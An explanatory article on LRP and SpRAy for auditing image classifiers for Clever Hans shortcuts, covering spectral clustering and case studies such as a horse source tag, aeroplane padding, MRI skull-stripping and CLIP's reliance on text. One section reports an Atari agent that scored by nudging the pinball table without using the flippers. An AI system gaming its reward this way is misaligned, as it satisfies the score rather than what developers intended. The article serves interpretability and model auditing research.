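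SpRAy groups all the samples in a class by the similarity of their heatmaps, so the auditor can look at a few examples from each group instead of hundreds of random ones.

### From heatmaps to a graph

The analyst first runs LRP on every image of one class to explain the network's score for that class. Working on one class at a time means the groups show different grounds for the same answer. It also keeps the computation manageable, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of images. ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, has roughly 840,000 pairs per class but 845 billion overall.

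The next step is to shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell, which gives a list of 400 numbers with the same total relevance. The list still shows roughly where the relevance lies but loses fine detail, and positive and negative scores within a cell can cancel. The grid size seems to matter little, since they got qualitatively similar results with 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 grids. Shrinking is necessary only if the heatmaps differ in size, but it also speeds up the analysis and makes the results more robust.

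The analyst then measures how far apart any two heatmaps are, usually by their Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between cells. The analyst links each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked two heatmaps even if only one was among the other's nearest neighbours. They gave every link a weight of 1. Weights based on the distances produced very similar results.

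The result is a graph, a set of points joined by links. Similar heatmaps have many links to one another and few to the rest. SpRAy finds these groups by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph.

Delzer and Bender note that the 2019 paper gives no reason for choosing spectral clustering over other methods. They suggest that one reason may be that it can find clusters of irregular shape. A common alternative, k-means, assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, so it works best for compact clusters. Suppose a watermark appears at a slightly different place along the bottom edge of each image. If the heatmaps are ordered by the watermark's position, each resembles the next, but the first and last have little in common. K-means might split these heatmaps into several clusters, while spectral clustering can group them all together through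 the similarities between neighbours.

### Counting clusters with the Laplacian

Let $W$ be the matrix of link weights, so that $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no link. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that contains the total weight of each heatmap's links. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

Take five heatmaps. The first three are all linked to one another, and the last two are linked only to each other. With link weights of 1, the Laplacian is

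$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Multiplying $L$ by (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives only zeros, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 in each of the first three rows. Multiplying it by (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) also gives only zeros, so both lists are eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two separate groups.

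This works for any graph. If we give each heatmap $i$ a value $v_i$, then

$$v^T L v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same value. Heatmaps in separate groups can have different values, so each group adds an independent set of values that makes the sum zero.

Groups of real heatmaps are rarely completely separate. If a link of weight 0.1 joins the third and fourth heatmaps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.08, 2.05, 3 and 3.07. There is now only one zero, because the graph is connected, but the second eigenvalue is still close to zero and the third is much larger. This jump is the eigengap, and the two eigenvalues before it indicate two clusters. With a link of weight 1, the second and third eigenvalues are 0.52 and 2.31, so the gap is smaller but still visible.

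The eigenvectors show which heatmap belongs to which cluster. With the weak link, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.08 gives the five heatmaps the values 0.37, 0.37, 0.34, −0.52 and −0.57, which separates the first three from the last two. For a larger set, the analyst takes the eigenvectors of the smallest few eigenvalues and uses each heatmap's values in them as its coordinates, called the spectral embedding. A simple method such as k-means can then group the heatmaps into clusters.

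The eigengap is less helpful when clusters overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues recreated an example from *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) by drawing random numbers from four bell curves centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. With 0.4, they were no longer all zero, but a clear gap remained after the fourth. With 0.8, the curves overlapped so much that there was no clear gap.

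With real heatmaps, the number of clusters can be uncertain even when the clusters are quite distinct. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier to which LRP also applies. Its heatmaps for horses produced gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. The researchers described four groups, but the eigenvalues alone would also have supported three.

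### Settings and the order of inspection

For the 2019 analysis, Lapuschkin and colleagues followed the tutorial's recommendations. They set the number of neighbours to $k = \log n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, and used the normalised Laplacian

$$L_{\mathrm{sym}} = D^{-1/2}\, L\, D^{-1/2}$$

The normalised Laplacian scales each entry by the total link weights of the two heatmaps concerned. In the example with two separate groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, so an auditor can compare classes of different sizes.

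The number of neighbours limits how small a separate cluster can be. For a class of 1,300 images, the logarithm is about 7.2, which rounds up to 8 neighbours. Each heatmap is then linked to eight others, so a group of eight or fewer always has links to the rest of the class. An artefact in 1% of these images affects 13 of them, which is enough for a separate cluster, but an artefact in only five images cannot form one, even if the model relies on it completely.

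When there are many classes, the auditor has to decide which to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked them by the second eigenvalue of $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$. This eigenvalue is zero if the graph splits into separate parts and small if only a few weak links connect the parts. A class with a low second eigenvalue is therefore more likely to contain a group of predictions that rest on different evidence from the others.

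For the Fisher vector classifier, horses had the lowest second eigenvalue of the 20 classes, which fits the classifier's known reliance on a source tag. Boats had the second lowest, and cars came third with a noticeably higher value. In the same ranking for a neural network that did not rely on the tag, horses came sixth.

The second eigenvalue should not be the only guide. The neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes ranked third, but they stood out because of unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. For the Fisher vector classifier, one peculiarity in the aeroplane class hardly showed in the eigenvalues, and the researchers noticed it on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps.

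They drew such maps with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a plane. They reused the links from the graph, treating linked heatmaps as close and unlinked ones as very far apart. They set the perplexity to 7 and the early exaggeration to 6. Perplexity roughly determines how many neighbours influence each point's position, and early exaggeration pulls groups together at the start of the calculation. The map is optional because SpRAy has already found the clusters by this point, but it lets the auditor see the groups and pick out examples. The distances between widely separated groups on a t-SNE map have little meaning.

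### Why SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of images

SpRAy clusters the heatmaps instead of the photographs, because clustering the photographs would group them by appearance. A source tag that covers 1% of a photograph hardly affects its distance from other photographs. But if the model gets half of its score from the tag, half of the relevance lies in that 1% of the heatmap, and the heatmap will closely resemble those of other photographs with a tag in the same place.

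Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on the horse class. The eigenvalues indicated that the photographs formed a single cluster, within which similarities mostly reflected the scene and its colours. The neural network's heatmaps also formed one cluster, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps split into well-separated groups. All three analyses used the same photographs, so the separate groups must have come from the way this classifier used them.

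SpRAy therefore tests the model more than the data. If a dataset contains a watermark that the model ignores, the watermark should not produce a cluster of heatmaps. The auditor may still want to know about the watermark, because another model trained on the same data could rely on it.

SpRAy can also give very different results for two models with similar accuracy. The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network had average precision scores of 80.45% and 81.60% for horses. Average precision is higher when a model ranks images with horses above those without. The scores did not show that one of the models relied on the tag.

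The clusters can only be as faithful as the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the neural network with the alpha-beta rule, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in every layer. When Sixt and colleagues tested this setting on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the later layers had little influence on the heatmaps. A cluster may therefore show a feature that the lower layers respond to strongly but that matters less for the final score. The auditor can check this by adding the feature to other images, or removing it, and rerunning the model.

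### Extensions for large datasets

Inspecting eigenvalues by hand is easy for 20 classes but harder for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) adapted SpRAy to this scale in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* and applied it to VGG-16. They kept the heatmaps at their full size of 224 by 224 pixels and linked each one to 10 neighbours instead of 8. Fewer neighbours split the graph into too many pieces, and more made little difference. They weighted a link 1 if each heatmap was among the other's nearest neighbours and 0.5 if only one was.

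They also computed only the 32 most informative eigenvectors of each class. For $n$ images, the number of operations in a full calculation grows with $n^3$, while finding $q$ eigenvectors takes on the order of $qn^2$. With 1,300 images and 32 eigenvectors, this suggests about a 40-fold reduction in computation.

To rank the classes, Anders and colleagues replaced the second eigenvalue with a separability score, $\tau$. They took the spectral embedding of a class, divided it into clusters with k-means and looked for the direction along which the clusters were furthest apart relative to their own spread. Along a single direction, the score is

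$$\frac{\sum_c (\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (x_i - \mu_c)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of heatmap $i$, $\mu_c$ is the mean of cluster $c$ and $\mu$ is the mean of all the heatmaps. Suppose one cluster has heatmaps at 0 and 2 and the other at 10 and 12. The cluster means are 1 and 11 and the overall mean is 6, so the score is (25 + 25)/4 = 12.5. If the second cluster's heatmaps are at 4 and 6 instead, the score falls to (4 + 4)/4 = 2.

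The researchers repeated this for every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and averaged the results, so they did not have to choose one number before ranking the classes. A high $\tau$ puts a class near the top of the list for inspection. The laptop class scored 4.77, the stethoscope class came second with 1.28, and the sliding door class came last with 0.41. The laptop class scored high because it included a set of computer-generated pictures of laptops in identical poses. Near-duplicates produce very similar heatmaps, so a high score may reflect how the images were collected as much as it reflects the model.

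Anders and colleagues also addressed a weakness of Euclidean distance, which compares heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose two heatmaps each have one unit of relevance in a single cell. The distance between them is 0 if the cell is the same and $\sqrt{2}$ if it differs, whether the two cells are adjacent or at opposite corners. Euclidean distance therefore works for watermarks that always appear in the same corner, but not for an object that can appear anywhere.

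The Wasserstein distance measures how much relevance we would have to move, and how far, to turn one heatmap into the other. Two heatmaps therefore count as more similar if their relevance lies in neighbouring cells than if it lies in opposite corners. A variant, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, ignores absolute positions and compares only the distances between points within each heatmap. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a pattern leaves these distances unchanged, so the pattern still counts as the same. The paper also claims that its comparison is independent of scale, which would require some form of normalisation because enlarging a pattern also enlarges the distances within it.

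Clusters based on the more flexible Gromov-Wasserstein distance were harder to understand. Some shared a feature wherever it appeared in the image, such as the face of a great grey owl or the head and bright neck of a ring-necked snake, but the researchers found it difficult to work out what united many of the clusters. Clusters based on Euclidean distance had their relevance in the same region, which was easier to see, so the researchers used that distance for the rest of their analysis. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance may still help an auditor find an artefact whose position varies between images.

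Finally, they computed the two-dimensional t-SNE map from the spectral embedding instead of the graph's links, which reduced the overlap between clusters. UMAP, a similar mapping method, produced clusters that were slightly tighter and further apart.

### Clustering at a deeper layer

An analyst can cluster the relevance of neurons in an intermediate layer instead of the pixel heatmaps. Neurons in deeper layers often respond to a more complex feature, such as a face, wherever it appears in the image. Two images with the same feature in different places may therefore have similar relevance at a deeper layer but very different heatmaps.

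Delzer and Bender describe another advantage. A background texture and a colour cast can cover the same pixels, so an ordinary heatmap cannot show which one mattered. If different neurons in a layer respond to the two features, clustering at that layer can separate the images by the feature the model used.

In a later version of their study, Anders and colleagues compared several layers of VGG-16. The laptop and mountain bike classes separated best at the input, where the most distinctive clusters shared simple visual patterns, while the swimming trunks class separated best at an intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that more complex artefacts separate best at deeper layers, but they base this suggestion on only three classes.

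People can't read relevance at a deeper layer as a picture, so to find out what a cluster has in common, the auditor has to look at the original images and their pixel heatmaps. The auditor also has to choose a layer, and if the best one depends on the artefact, the auditor can't know it in advance. Analysing several layers is therefore safer than relying on one.

### Software

Lapuschkin and colleagues used their own LRP toolbox with general clustering software. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) presents three open-source programs for the whole process. Zennit computes the heatmaps for models written in PyTorch, a neural network library, and lets the analyst choose the propagation rules. CoRelAy runs the steps that follow, such as clustering and mapping. ViRelAy displays the images, heatmaps, clusters and maps together so a user can explore them interactively.

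The developers report that they used the three programs together to analyse millions of ImageNet images. Because the programs are separate, one person in an audit can compute the heatmaps and clusters, and another can examine the results without running the model. The second person still needs to know which propagation rules, distance measure and number of neighbours the first one chose.

### What a cluster means

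SpRAy outputs numbered groups without naming the feature that the heatmaps in a group share or determining whether the model should use that feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated, which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that it summarised the horse classifier's strategies without any human interaction. The grouping was automatic, but people looked at the groups and recognised a source tag in some of them and riding hurdles in another.

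The number of clusters may also differ from the number of strategies. The source tag produced two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, so an auditor who counted clusters would have counted the same strategy twice. If an artefact appears in every image of a class, however, all the heatmaps may highlight it and form a single cluster, as they might for a model that relies on the right evidence. The auditor should therefore look at typical examples from the main cluster as well as the unusual ones.

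The most distinct cluster is not necessarily the most suspicious. Anders and colleagues divided the images for the class "swimming trunks" into 32 clusters and left out one at a time to see which contributed most to the separability score. The top two contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not by themselves lead the model to predict them. The researchers conclude that identifying such a strategy still requires human judgement and knowledge of the subject.

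## What have LRP and SpRAy revealed about trained models?

Researchers using LRP and SpRAy have found a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the images, a network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photograph, and several models that relied on text or on people in the background. A heatmap alone suggests which feature a model may be using. The evidence is strongest where researchers then changed that feature and saw the output change.

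### Horses with a source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photograph dataset. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, but LRP gave very different heatmaps for them. For one photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly in the lower left corner, where there was a source tag. The researchers then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images, which came from the same horse-themed website. Others had used the dataset as a benchmark for almost a decade, apparently without noticing the tags.

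The researchers edited photographs to confirm the finding. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the network's score or heatmap. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it. When they added the tag, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

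These edits cover only a few images, but the researchers also compared results across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the tag made little difference to the network. Tagged photographs may differ from untagged ones in other ways, so this comparison supports the evidence from the edits but could not replace it.

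In the same dataset, both models detected more of the horses in photographs with riding hurdles, but LRP suggests that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. LRP placed that classifier's relevance on the hurdles and the network's on the horse and the rider's knees. The network may have done better on these photographs because jumping horses are often photographed from the front, a pose that may be easy to recognise. The researchers did not report removing any hurdles, so the claim that the Fisher vector classifier used them has weaker support than the claim about the tag.

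LRP and manual inspection first showed that the classifier relied on a source tag in images of horses. SpRAy came later, and two of its four clusters showed the tag, one showed hurdles, and one showed a horse and rider. SpRAy's developers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was a useful check on the method but not a new discovery.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only one of their models relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate features for eight overlapping areas of the image, so it can easily learn that something in one corner matters. The neural network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that another neural network, a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs, also gave the tag high relevance. The study used a version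 of LRP that produces a range of heatmaps for each image, and the tag stood out even at the low end of that range. This makes it less likely that the relevance was due to chance, but editing out the tag would be a stronger test.

### Water instead of boats

For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the water in the lower part of the image. The boats often received negative relevance because they hid some of the water. In a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the classifier found evidence against a boat and predicted an aeroplane, while the network found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier still had an average precision of 70.88% for boats because most boats in the collection are on water.

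Lapuschkin and colleagues measured this reliance on context with the boxes that people had drawn around each object. They considered only pixels with positive relevance and computed

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean relevance outside the boxes}}{\text{mean relevance inside the boxes}}$$

If the mean positive relevance is 0.1 outside the object and 0.4 inside it, $\mu$ is 0.25. A value above 1 means that positive relevance is more intense in the background than on the object. The network had much lower values than the Fisher vector classifier for most classes. Its higher values were for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same room.

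The ratio is an average over a class, so it can miss a strategy that the model uses for only some images. The network's value for aeroplanes was low, which suggested that it recognised the aeroplanes themselves, but SpRAy showed that it also relied on something else.

### Padding around aeroplanes

The network accepts only square images, so the researchers shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the edge pixels. A wide photograph of an aeroplane in the sky therefore gained plain blue bands at the top and bottom.

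SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane images with strong relevance along the plain bands added to make the images square. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps by hand. They suspected that the network had learned to associate plain borders with aeroplanes, so they made the images square in five other ways: cropping the photograph, mirroring its edge, or adding bands of sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise.

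For photographs of aeroplanes, all five alternatives to repeated edge pixels lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping did, and much less than random colours. Noise also removed the relevance from the borders but left the heatmap over the photograph itself almost unchanged.

A lower score is not conclusive, because bands of noise look unlike anything in the training data and might reduce the score for that reason alone. The results for photographs without aeroplanes are more convincing, because plain bands in a suitable colour raised their aeroplane score, which unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain. Plain bands also had a larger effect on about 3,800 wide photographs, where they lie at the top and bottom, than on about 900 upright ones, where they lie at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where most of the border relevance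 was at the top and bottom.

The tests also make the finding less dependent on LRP and the choice of propagation rule, because they measure the final score directly.

The LRP and SpRAy results do not show how many mistakes the padding caused. The network's average precision for aeroplanes was 88.08%, and the researchers concluded that the network did not depend mainly on the borders. They warn that it might give many false alarms on camera images of an empty sky, but they did not test this.

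The developers added the artefact while preparing the data, so an auditor who checked only the original photographs would not have found it.

### Agents playing Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that play video games. Each network receives the last four frames of the game and estimates the long-term reward of every possible action. The software usually performs the action with the highest estimate, and LRP explains that estimate.

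In Video Pinball, the agent never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the virtual table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. At first, the heatmaps highlighted the ball, a scoring element at the top right, and the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the ball's passes through that element. Four passes earn an extra ball. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to an element at the top left, where the agent scored repeatedly. The flippers received no noticeable relevance at any point.

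The researchers checked the heatmaps against recordings of the game, which showed the same sequence. This check provides weaker evidence than an intervention such as hiding the icons, which would show directly whether the agent uses them to decide when to change sides.

Nudging earns points in this game, so it is not strictly a Clever Hans strategy. Whether it counts as cheating depends on what the developers wanted the agent to learn. It would probably fail on a real pinball machine, which tilts after a few strong pushes.

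In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and quickly destroys more bricks. To see when the agents learned this, the researchers trained six networks, saved each one 200 times during training and explained the decisions of all these versions on the same recorded screens. For each object, they computed

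$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{total relevance}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of the screen}}{\text{area of the object}}$$

An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 10% of the relevance has an $r$ of 10. The ball became important first, followed by the paddle. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after about 40 of the 200 stages and levelled off after about 80. Sensitivity analysis did not respond to the tunnel at all.

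Trained agents do build tunnels, which supports this account. However, the heatmaps cannot show why an agent moved left instead of right. The researchers used the positive-only rule in all but the lowest layers, and heatmaps made this way may look much the same for every action.

Watching the games also showed that, late in a game, an agent that had lost the ball sometimes kept selecting the move-right action with the paddle already at the edge, instead of launching a new ball. The game continued only when the software selected a random action, which it did 10% of the time. The heatmaps showed that the paddle had lost most of its relevance by then.

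The researchers found all these behaviours with LRP and by watching the games. They then ran SpRAy on about 95 seconds of each game. It grouped the heatmaps by phase of play, such as before and after the ball got above the wall, but revealed no new strategy.

### Brain scans without the skull

Data preparation can also introduce a cue in medical imaging. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, in which software removes the skull and other tissue around the brain from a scan. They used 990 MRI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, and matched the two groups by age and sex. They kept each person's scans together when splitting the data for training and testing, so the network could not succeed by matching test scans to people in the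 training data.

They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version kept the normal grey values and the other three were black and white, each made with a different brightness threshold. The black-and-white scans lose the texture of the brain tissue but keep the outline of the brain and, at higher thresholds, some of its inner structures.

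With normal grey values, the average accuracy was 81.6% without the skull and 71.1% with it. In black and white, accuracy without the skull was still 78.1% to 81.6%, so a network could do nearly as well without the texture. Accuracy on the grey scans was more than ten percentage points lower with the skull than without it, although the paper's abstract describes performance as stable across all versions.

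LRP placed most of the relevance for the skull-stripped scans at the edge of the brain. The heatmaps were similar whether the network had trained on grey or black-and-white scans, with average correlations of 0.51 to 0.58. The correlation was only 0.13 between heatmaps for grey scans with and without the skull. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping led the network to rely on the outline and volume of the brain, and they call this a Clever Hans effect.

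That label is debatable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors use brain volume as a marker. The experiment is also less direct than removing a source tag, because the researchers trained a new network on each version. This shows that a network can manage without texture, but not that the original one ignored it. They also used the positive-only rule, so the relevance at the brain's edge may partly reflect how strongly the lower layers respond to any sharp edge.

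Tests on scans from two Austrian studies provide better evidence that the outline is an unreliable basis for diagnosis. Average accuracy fell to 72.9% for the networks trained on stripped grey scans, almost the same as the 72.3% for those trained on grey scans with the skull. For two of the black-and-white versions without the skull, it fell to 58.5% and 52.2%. Although the preparation steps were identical, skull-stripping had produced a systematic difference in brain volume between the original and Austrian scans, which the researchers suggest caused much of the decline.

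SpRAy played only a secondary role in the study. It found three groups of heatmaps for the network trained on black-and-white scans that included the skull and were made with the highest threshold. One group highlighted parts of the skull. The researchers called this an unexpected way to detect Alzheimer's disease but did not test whether changing the skull would change the diagnosis. If the network does use the skull, leaving it in the scans also carries a risk.

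### Logos on garbage trucks

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used an extended version of SpRAy to search for artefacts in ImageNet and in collections of face and skin lesion images. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) note in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that this work drew attention to ImageNet classifiers that use a logo to recognise garbage trucks.

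Anders and colleagues explain why a model may use such a logo without depending on it completely. They compare Clever Hans artefacts with backdoors, which are patterns an attacker adds to training images of other classes while changing their labels. A backdoor is the only feature in those images that points to the attacker's label, so the model has to rely on it. A logo usually appears on a photograph that also shows a garbage truck, so the model can learn from both, which makes the logo's influence weaker and harder to detect.

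Kauffmann and colleagues tested how a logo affected the classification of eight kinds of truck and similar vehicles. They added the logo to every test photograph, so its presence no longer indicated the class. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. This may not have been the network that Anders and colleagues studied, but the small drop fits their account.

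A classifier built on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, changed more, with its accuracy falling from 85.0% to 80.5%. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on images with the logo rose to 85.0%, which supports the view that CLIP's response to text had caused the fall.

### Models trained without labels

CLIP is an example of unsupervised learning, in which a model learns without labels for a particular task. Developers often use such a model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier on these lists. If the lists reflect text in the image more than the object, every classifier that uses them may have the same fault. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) is mainly about this problem.

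They found the fault with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. The model measures similarity by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. BiLRP runs LRP on each number in both images and multiplies the relevance scores:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number for image $x$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every score for one image by every score for the other. Suppose a number is 4 for the first X-ray, with 3 from a text label and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray it is 3, with 2 from the label and 1 from the lungs. The number then contributes 4 × 3 = 12 to the similarity. The labels account for 3 × 2 = 6 of this, the lungs for 1 × 1 = 1, and the pairs of a label with lungs for the remaining 5.

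Researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and found that much of the similarity between chest X-rays from people with COVID-19 came from text on the scans. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6% when both classes counted equally, but its errors on scans without COVID-19 depended on which of two sources they came from. It classified every scan from the larger source correctly, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the scans without it from the smaller, more varied source. The test set had only 25 of these scans, so the classifier made about 10 errors.

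The researchers attribute these errors to the text, which appears in the smaller collection whether or not the patient has COVID-19. This is plausible, but the scans from the two sources may differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the text. Removing the text from the same scans would be a more direct test.

BiLRP showed that three unsupervised models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. The researchers then tested the classifiers only on photographs with people and balanced the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer helped with classification.

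| Model behind the classifier | All fish photographs | Photographs with people | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 2.7 |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 3.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 7.5 |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 2.0 |

The model trained with labels also lost two percentage points, so photographs with people may be harder. The evidence of a larger problem is clear for Barlow Twins, but the difference is small for CLIP and SimCLR.

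Kauffmann and colleagues trace the fault to how these models learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and they can often do this using only a person in the middle. CLIP learns from captions, which often relate to text or faces in the image. Adding more photographs of the same kind would probably not solve the problem, because the training task favours these features.

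### Fine detail in factory photographs

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a system for detecting defects in manufactured products. It learns only from pictures of intact products and gives a new picture a high score if its pixels differ greatly from those of the most similar training pictures.

Ordinary LRP heatmaps placed much of the relevance on the defects but some on the background. To find out why, the researchers split the score by how fine the pattern was, as well as by location. Suppose a picture differs from a training picture by 3 in one pixel and by 1 in the next. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. It can also be split into the part the pixels share, (3 + 1)²/2 = 8, and the contrast between them, (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. The total is still 10, but this second split separates coarse patterns from fine ones.

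This analysis showed that the unexplained background relevance came mostly from very fine detail. The researchers confirmed the system's dependence on this detail by changing how the software shrank the photographs. The new method smoothed the pixels and produced better pictures, but the system then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The score of PatchCore, a more advanced system, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

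Like the aeroplane padding, this fault depended on a preparation step that most people would consider harmless. The researchers found it with an extension of LRP, not with SpRAy.

### Artefacts that nobody reported

All these cases are published successes, so they do not show how often LRP or SpRAy misses an artefact. A team that examines a model and finds nothing unusual has less reason to write a paper. All the cases also involve images, including scans and game screens. Kauffmann and colleagues expect their approach to work for time series and language models, but they did not test this in their experiments.

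Even a thorough study of one dataset cannot show what share of artefacts a method misses unless researchers know how many exist. Nobody knows, for example, whether SpRAy missed other faults in the network that relied on padding. To measure how often a method fails, researchers need models in which they have planted the artefacts themselves.

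## How reliably does SpRAy find an artefact, and do repairs based on it work?

Delzer and Bender trained networks on image datasets with known spurious correlations, then checked whether SpRAy could sort the images correctly. The resulting labels were almost perfect when the misleading feature was the brightness of the background, but in four of nine settings they could not obtain a complete set of usable labels. Where they obtained labels, they used them to repair the networks. Most of these repairs raised average accuracy, but some made the network worse on the images it already classified least accurately.

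### Nine settings with a known answer

The study uses five two-class datasets. In each dataset, one feature is spuriously correlated with the class. Delzer and Bender call this feature a confounder, a broader term than artefact because it also covers ordinary properties such as a person's gender.

| Dataset | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
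| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets come in two versions, each with 500 images per class for training and validation. In the symmetric version, 490 images in one class have one value of the confounder and 490 in the other have the opposite value, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, the first class is split evenly, and the second has 490 images with one value and ten with the other. Follicles is a real medical dataset of 1,507 images with a weaker natural correlation, which the researchers did not change.

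They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, for each setting. The network for symmetric Squares got 97.5% of the validation images right. On test images with equal numbers from all four groups, it got 51.1% right, barely better than guessing, and in the worst group it got 1.8% right.

### How many labels were right?

Delzer and Bender obtained group labels by clustering attributions from concept relevance propagation, a variant of LRP that can restrict relevance to chosen neurons. They inspected maps of the clusters and assigned the labels largely by hand. The table shows the percentage of images in each resulting group that belonged there. Bold figures are for groups that should have had ten images.

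| Setting | Class A, first value | Class A, second value | Class B, first value | Class B, second value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | **100.0** | **81.8** | 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 | **100.0** |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 99.1 | **20.0** | **58.3** | 99.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | – | – | – | – |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | – | – | – | – |
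| Camelyon17, symmetric | – | – | **72.7** | 99.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3 | 64.5 | 99.8 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 87.3 | 76.1 | 63.4 | 96.5 |

The paper's text lists the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling among the failures, but its tables include labels and repairs for that version and none for the asymmetric one. The group sizes for Follicles also differ between the dataset description and the table of labels, so the percentages for Follicles are somewhat uncertain.

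The 20% figure is for people who are not smiling but have an opaque watermark. SpRAy's group of 30 images included only six of the ten that belonged there. These labels are a poor basis for a repair, because four out of five images in the group are wrong. They could still help an auditor find the problem, since an opaque watermark appears in 20% of this group and only 2% of the class. Individual heatmaps from this dataset also clearly highlight the watermark.

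SpRAy failed more seriously on the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling. The network got only 1.0% of its worst group right, which suggests that it relied heavily on the watermark, yet the researchers found no usable clusters. The result for CelebA Blond is harder to interpret. The network's worst-group accuracy was about 40%, so it probably relied less on gender, and a feature that a network uses only weakly may not produce separate clusters.

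### Why the clusters did not match the labels

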